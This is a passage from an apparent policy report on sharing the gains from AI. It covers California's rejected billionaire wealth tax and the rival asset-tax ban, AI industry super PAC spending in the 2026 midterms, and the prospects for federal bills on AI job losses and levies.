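In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-off 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The health workers' union behind the proposition expected the tax to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, and billionaires spent $378 million against it, according to Hwang (2026) in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*.

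Olson's theory that small groups with large stakes organise more easily fits this contest well. Opponents spent less than 0.4% of what the tax would have cost them, and outspent its supporters by more than ten to one. But Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and the state's largest teachers' union also campaigned against the tax. Opponents warned too that billionaires would leave, a serious risk in a state that relies heavily on income tax from the rich. A shift of three voters in a hundred would have reversed the result, so any of these factors could have decided it.

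Voters were more supportive of other taxes on the rich that year, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

| State | Measure | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | One-off 5% tax on wealth of billionaires | Voters rejected it |
| California | Higher rates on individual incomes above $371,000, extended indefinitely | Voters approved it |
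| Washington | 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million | Voters upheld it |
| Colorado | Graduated income tax, with 8.4% above $1 million | Voters approved it |
| Hawaii, Maine, Rhode Island | New taxes on people with incomes above $1 million | Legislatures passed them |

LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) calls the Californian results mixed, but taken together the votes suggest a pattern, since taxes on high incomes passed and the tax on assets failed. Opponents spent far less on the Washington and Colorado measures than on California's, so it is unclear how much of the asset tax's defeat was due to voters' dislike of such taxes and how much to the campaign against it.

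The distinction matters for AI because an income tax does not reach gains on shares that founders have not sold. A state tax on salaries above $1 million could therefore miss nearly all the growth in an AI founder's fortune.

California's billionaires also came out of the fight with lasting protection against wealth taxes. They put a rival measure, Proposition 42, on the ballot (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). It passed narrowly and bars the state from taxing people's financial assets in future. Legislators cannot override it, so supporters of a wealth tax, who plan to try again in 2028, would first have to persuade voters to undo the ban. Setting rules early can help people who want to share the gains from automation, but in California owners used that method first to protect their wealth.

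### Political money from the AI industry

AI companies and their investors were less successful with candidates. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

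Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. In November, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". She also lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the groups changed tactics after a backlash in both parties.

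These results do not show that the industry lacks influence. Most Republicans did badly in the closest races, whoever funded them, and Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where spending earns goodwill but does not decide the result. The groups also had aims other than stopping redistribution. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them. Nobody yet knows how much the companies would spend against a bill that took half their stock, but spending by California's billionaires gives some idea. Sanders told Roll Call that AI executives are already harder to talk to because their companies can spend against opponents.

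On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Many presumably objected to the noise or the cost of electricity rather than to automation, but the result resembles what Gallego and colleagues found in Spain, where worried workers preferred stopping the technology to being compensated for it.

### The bills after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They took at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 in the House, as Mesa reports. They take control in January 2027, when every bill that has not passed expires, so Wyden, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

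Wyden's plan to improve unemployment insurance has gained the most from the election. In October, Blake thought it was unlikely to get through the Finance Committee, which Republicans controlled, but Wyden will probably chair that committee from January. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, is a co-sponsor. But OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026) reports that Wyden's stated priorities are health coverage and tariffs. An AI jobs bill would compete with them for time and money.

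Sanders is due to lead the committee on health, education and labour, which would let him hold hearings on job losses. But his wealth fund depends on a tax, and tax bills normally go through Wyden's committee. In a speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and promised to bring back a different bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), that bill has not moved since September. Casar, the sponsor of the token tax, co-authored the bill.

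Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, six more than the Democrats are sure of. A procedure called reconciliation lets a simple majority pass taxes and spending, but President Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives. Until 2029, a law to share the gains from AI therefore needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Trump likes the idea of the public owning a stake in AI, but nothing suggests he would sign a compulsory levy.

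Bills with sponsors in both parties propose much less. Osmonbekov lists one that would improve the tracking of AI-related layoffs and study a rapid retraining programme, and another that would refund 30% of what companies spend on training staff in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Both would do more to prepare for a shock than to cover its costs, and they resemble the job and training policies that did best in CSAIP's survey.

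### Has any government acted?

As of December 2026, no national government appears to have enacted a tax or dividend designed to share the gains from AI. South Korea came close in 2017, but what newspapers called the first robot tax only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. The European Parliament rejected a proposal to call for a tax on robots the same year.

In the United States, the Trump administration has arranged to take a cut of Nvidia's sales of AI chips to Chinese companies. The government receives money from the AI boom this way, but Congress did not vote for the arrangement and none of the money is reserved for displaced workers. Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, a senior Democrat on tax policy, began investigating the arrangement in November, according to the Senate Finance Committee. The new state taxes on incomes above $1 million may collect more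 from people who gain from AI, although they were not written with AI in mind.
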